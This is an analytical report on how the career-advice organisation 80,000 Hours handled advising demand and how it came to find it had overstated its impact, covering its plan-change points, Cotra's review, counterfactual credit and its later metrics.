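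Some applicants never heard that they had been turned down. From about 2017, a form for would-be China specialists invited readers to "speak to us", but the responses went to an outside contractor who did not reply to people he rejected. 80,000 Hours had not told him when it changed its policy on replies. About 200 people had filled in the form before staff noticed the problem in mid-2020, and at least one believed that the main advising programme had rejected them. 80,000 Hours replaced this and several other neglected forms with links to the ordinary application.

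Another complaint was that readers had become fixated on the few jobs at effective altruist organisations. Hutchinson agreed that the vast majority should work elsewhere, for example in government, think tanks, foundations or influential companies. Her account of advising helps explain the fixation. She was most useful when she could suggest a particular vacancy, and vacancies are much easier to track at a handful of small organisations than across the whole British government. 80,000 Hours tried to correct this with podcast episodes and a larger job board, and almost all the jobs it added were outside the movement.

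Todd argued in defence that a small team does better by specialising. He thought 80,000 Hours had started too many things at once and would have grown faster with a narrower focus. This is persuasive for one-on-one advice, since an hour spent on one applicant can't be spent on another, but it doesn't excuse the delay in telling people who the service was for. 80,000 Hours admitted that an earlier announcement might have encouraged others to fill the gaps sooner. Hutchinson's team also had no time to write a guide for local groups or train their advisers, though doing so might have helped many of the people it turned away.

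Other groups had begun to offer career advice by April 2020. One new programme mainly advised undergraduates, and another organisation specialised in careers in animal advocacy. Todd welcomed both, but warned founders that 80,000 Hours could rarely promise to refer people to a new service before seeing it.

### Advising since 2020

In April 2020 the organisation expected to advise 200 to 300 people that year and thought it unlikely that capacity would ever grow by more than 50% a year. Todd later reported that the team had missed its 2020 target for calls. Growth then came much faster than forecast, as figures from 80,000 Hours show:

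| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 38 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

The number of calls almost tripled in 2021 alone. Advisees' average rating of how useful the calls were stayed close to 6 out of 7 throughout, so they do not seem to have been disappointed as the programme grew. But applications grew even faster than calls, and by 2024 an applicant's chance of getting a call was less than half what it had been in 2020.

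By September 2025 the team had raised its standard for accepting applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. It had also started approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, without waiting for them to apply. It had hired a specialist to build AI tools, such as a chatbot to help people prepare for calls. Staffing was still the main limit on growth.

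## How 80,000 Hours found it had overstated its impact

80,000 Hours could count its calls exactly, but calls only matter if people go on to do more good. To find out whether they did, it relied mainly on people's own accounts of their careers and why they had changed them.

### How a career change earned points

80,000 Hours at first used a simple method to estimate its impact. In *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), it counted 107 significant plan changes and estimated that these would redirect at least 85 years of work over the next four years. It put its own costs at about 18 years of work, partly by converting money into labour. The redirected work therefore needed to become only about 20% more valuable to justify those costs.

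The later points system, IASPC, also weighted each change by how much it mattered. When somebody reported a change, in a survey or after getting advice, staff rated it by judging how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much the person's impact had risen. Two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 added up to 21 points.

About a quarter of the changes rated 1 were people pledging to give away part of their income. A 10 often meant someone had roughly a 10% chance of reaching a position worth 100. For the biggest changes, staff also spoke to the person, wrote a case study and usually asked donors and relevant organisations what the change was worth. They lowered the rating if the person didn't follow through. Ratings could also be negative, but by the end of 2018, staff had recorded only five cases where they thought 80,000 Hours had made someone's impact worse.

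The staff did not think the points matched the real differences in value. In the comments on its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours (2017) put an average change rated 1 at $7,000 in donations and one rated 100 at over $1 million, a ratio of more than 140 to 1. It later worked out revised weights of 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000 points for the four ratings. The totals for the last two years of the system were:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
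|---|---|---|
| Changes rated 1 | 632 | 487 |
| Changes rated 10 | 50 | 38 |
| Changes rated 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Changes rated 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Total points, original weights | 2,211 | 1,713 |
| Total points, revised weights | 3,072 | 2,068 |

(The rows don't multiply out exactly. When staff raised a rating they added only the difference, and they took points away for plans that fell through.)

One person's change, out of 685 recorded in 2017, accounted for up to 1,000 of that year's 2,211 points, or up to 2,000 of the 3,072 under the revised weights. Whether 80,000 Hours seemed to be growing also depended on this change. The total fell by 23% in 2018, or by 33% with the revised weights. 80,000 Hours calculated that without the change rated 1,000, the total would have risen by 28%, or by 73% with the revised weights.

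The smaller ratings had a different weakness, because the number of them depended on how hard the team looked for changes. The team removed several requests to fill in a survey from the website in 2018, and the number of people filling in an impact survey dropped from 6,680 to 3,909. The staff thought this was the main reason they found 145 fewer changes rated 1.

A year's points were also a poor measure of that year's work. The staff had guessed that 80,000 Hours would still get about 1,100 points in 2018 if they cut it back to one person who kept the website running and continued to record changes.

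### A funder checks the stories

Funders paid some attention to the points. Open Philanthropy (2017) cited a total of about 1,500 points, about 900 of them from 2016, in its case for a grant.

In the comments on the 2017 review, a reader called Jan questioned the highest ratings. Several of the highest-rated changes involved people taking jobs at effective altruist organisations, and Jan had the impression that these organisations usually had several good candidates to choose from. If so, 80,000 Hours should count only how much better the person hired was than the next best candidate.

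Todd replied that the staff subtracted what the person would have achieved otherwise, and allowed for other people in the community who might soon have caused a similar change. He thought the first adjustment mattered less than it seemed. If a new job does ten times as much good as the old one, subtracting the old one takes off only 10%, and if it does twice as much, subtracting it takes off 50%. He answered Jan's point about other candidates by citing a survey in which effective altruist organisations put a high value on extra staff even after allowing for replacements. 80,000 Hours later decided that it should have been more sceptical of its talent survey, partly because hiring and managing new people can take so much of senior staff's time.

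Todd's arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the person would otherwise have stayed in the old job. If they would have made the same move anyway, 80,000 Hours achieved almost nothing by advising them, however poor the old job was.

In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review. She asked them in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some said the organisation had played a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on the recorded plan changes by a factor of two.

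80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it discovered that year. When it reviewed its earlier claims, five changes formerly rated 100 or more, roughly a quarter of its best cases, did not meet its new standard. It remained unsure how far to lower its overall estimate, but thought its new standard was similar to Cotra's.

How much a factor of two matters depends on what a plan change is worth. In the 2018 review, Todd estimated that 100 points took $45,000 and 0.45 years of staff time. He thought the median change rated 100 was worth at least a year of work by someone as effective as his own staff, more than double the staff time it took. If half the impact was illusory, the staff time doubles to 0.9 years and most of that margin disappears. But donors and researchers typically valued such a change at $1 million or more, and a doubled cost of $90,000 is still less than a tenth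 of that. The plan to grow to 25 staff used the same points, so it also looked much safer on the donors' valuation than on Todd's.

The review had warned that the true value might be significantly lower. It had also said that the examples became convincing as a group. That is true if the errors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low, but not if the staff make the same generous assumption about everybody.

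### Speed-ups and trajectory changes

The assumption was about what would have happened later without the advice. A trajectory change alters the long-term direction of a career in a way that would not have happened otherwise, while a speed-up only brings forward a move the person would have made anyway. The two can look identical at the time of the advice, because in both cases someone leaves one job for a better one.

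Suppose a software engineer moves into AI safety after getting advice. The advice adds 30 years of work in the field if she would never have moved otherwise, but only two if she would have moved two years later. If the staff think these are equally likely, they will estimate an expected gain of 16 years (half of 30 plus half of 2). But if the chance that she would never have moved is really 20%, the expected gain is 7.6 years (20% of 30 plus 80% of 2). The staff have then overstated their impact by a factor of about two, even though they were right about the engineer, the job and the value of the work.

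80,000 Hours concluded that it had overestimated how easy it is to cause trajectory changes, especially among people who already had ties to effective altruism. The community often helps such people change careers without 80,000 Hours' involvement.

The staff knew about speed-ups before 2019. Michael Page, one of the main examples in their 2018 review, had been a lawyer who earned to give. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought forward his move into direct work by two years. Other cases were harder to classify. Caleb, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government, was already committed to reducing existential risk when he applied for advice in 2017. After discussing courses abroad and meeting people who were applying to them, he went to study security at Georgetown University in Washington. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that he would have been on this path anyway. But he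 thought he would otherwise have been taking a less prestigious master's degree in New Zealand or still working in government there. He would still have had the same long-term aim and been open to moving overseas later. The advice probably changed which course he took, but its effect on his career depends on what he would have done several years later without it.

Even the speed-ups were worth less than the staff had assumed, because they had not properly counted the career capital people would have gained in the meantime. Suppose the engineer would have spent her two extra years learning skills that made her 5% more productive in AI safety. Her 28 years of work there would then have been worth 29.4 years at her original productivity, compared with 30 if she moved at once. The two-year speed-up is therefore worth about seven months.

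80,000 Hours also found that its estimates of opportunity cost, meaning what its staff and money could have achieved elsewhere, were confused, which probably made it look more cost-effective than it was. It found that its case studies often sounded more optimistic than the staff intended, and that they had investigated the top changes less thoroughly than they should have.

At least one error understated 80,000 Hours' impact. In 2018 the staff gradually became stricter about which changes deserved a 10, and they thought this had led them to undercount such changes by about 20%. The undercount made 2018 look worse compared with 2017, but it did not correct the biggest ratings, which supplied most of the points.

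### Sharing the credit

Better evidence about what would have happened doesn't settle how to divide the credit. In a footnote to the appendix of its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours illustrated this with an imaginary person called Sally, who makes a career change worth 50 units of good. One group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour, and she would not have changed without help from both. Each group can truthfully say that the 50 units would have been lost without it, so together they claim 100. The second group also appears to have produced 50 units in one hour, which makes it look like a very good place to donate.

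The opposite can happen too. If help from either group would have been enough, Sally would still have changed without one of them. Neither group therefore gets any credit, although she would not have changed without help from at least one.

After 80,000 Hours introduced people to experts, the experts often did much of the remaining work of persuading them to change careers. If the experts' employers also measured their counterfactual impact, they could claim the same career changes. A donor who added up everyone's claims would then count those changes twice, even if every claim were accurate.

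The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the credit. It averages what each group adds over every order in which the groups could have arrived. Each group would get 25 units in both versions of Sally's story, so the shares add up to the right total. But calculating it for a real career requires guessing what would have happened with every combination of helpers, and the staff were struggling to guess what would have happened without just one. 80,000 Hours had considered other methods of sharing credit, found major drawbacks in each, and continued to estimate counterfactual impact.

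### Two replacements for the points

In 2019, 80,000 Hours put about one person-year of work into two new systems. Many donors had not found the points useful, and the points had often not helped staff decide what to work on.

Under the first system, staff examined in depth the "top plan changes", the few they expected to account for most of their impact. They began to require more evidence than a person's own statement that 80,000 Hours had changed the course of their career. They also began work on a new template for case studies, with more detailed questions about other influences and what would otherwise have happened. They expressed the value of plan changes in a unit called the DIPY, which adjusts for how much good staff think the new work does. This adjustment can outweigh every other factor, so somebody who doubts that AI is dangerous, or who fears that safety researchers end up helping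 AI companies move faster, could value the same move into AI safety at zero or less.

The second system counted "criteria-based plan changes", which had to meet fixed conditions. In the 2022 user survey, people qualified if they had taken a different job or graduate course and reported at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. Staff could check this quickly and were more likely to agree with each other, but the system again relied on people's own estimates of what they would have done otherwise. A 30% threshold also includes many people who would probably have made the same choice anyway.

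For 2020, Todd reported 188 criteria-based plan changes and 11 net new top plan changes, after the team added twelve and removed one that it had reassessed. He also now thought that 80,000 Hours had produced 20% fewer plan changes per full-time staff member in 2018–2019 than he had estimated a year before, but that it had done better in 2016–2017 than he had thought.

Todd was disappointed that neither 2018 nor 2019 seemed to have produced as many plan changes as 2017, despite a larger budget. His leading explanation was that the website's audience had grown so quickly from 2015 to 2017 that it reached many people who were ready to change careers, a one-time gain. He now expected plan changes to grow no faster than the staff.

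The 2022 survey identified 266 criteria-based plan changes, but 80,000 Hours staff thought only 19 of them were among the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact. Arden Koehler, who led the website team, reported in an EA Forum comment that 1,021 of the 2,138 respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact and 26 said it had reduced it. Those 26 tended to mention demoralisation or career choices that suited them badly. Koehler pointed out that people who answer such a survey are not typical, so nobody should take the ratio at face value.

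Brenton Mayer, who used to be responsible for the evaluation, thought the DIPY was the closest he had come to a single measure he could rely on, but still saw major problems with it. The figures arrived years late and took hundreds of hours to compile. Raters disagreed with each other, and the same rater might judge a case differently at another time. DIPYs covered only a small fraction of the organisation's impact and left out side effects on other people. Outsiders could not check the figures because the case studies were private.

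Mayer also worried that people might be too kind to 80,000 Hours when its own staff asked the questions. That may help explain why Cotra got different answers, although she also asked for more detail. *Improving impact infrastructure in the talent space*, a study of how funders assess organisations that help people with their careers, suggests exploring an independent agency to evaluate them. It could ask the same questions of people several organisations had helped, and would notice when two organisations claimed credit for the same person.

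### What 80,000 Hours measures now

80,000 Hours last calculated DIPYs in 2020 and, according to Koehler, does not give them much weight. It kept counting plan changes for longer. While raising money in December 2023, it said it had tracked 604 plan changes by the end of 2022, which it described as major decisions that people "say they might not have done without us". It guessed that the true number was closer to 2,000, because it heard about only a fraction of them. That guess about people who never got in touch more than triples the total, so it matters more than the factor of two that Cotra found.

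In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours gave no total for plan changes or DIPYs. It reported mainly "lead metrics", such as hours spent on its articles and podcast, advising calls, and clicks on job listings. Staff can measure these quickly and think they tend to result in valuable career changes later. But an audience can grow without bringing in more of the people who will change careers. 80,000 Hours found a similar problem in 2025, when an internal analysis suggested that its advertising was not attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It planned to cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to $1 million. It also hired someone to study the impact of its programmes full-time.

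For headhunting, 80,000 Hours uses a narrower test that employers can answer, which is whether they hired somebody they had not been considering and who had not applied by another route. It counted 15 such cases in the first part of 2025. This is better evidence than the person's guess about an alternative career, though it doesn't show what the person would have done instead or how good the next candidate was.

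80,000 Hours now publishes shorter updates every six months, according to its *Organisational reviews* page. For the *Half-year update* (2026), staff surveyed 91 organisations about the job board and learned of around 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates had come through the board. Some of these candidates would presumably have found the same vacancy elsewhere.
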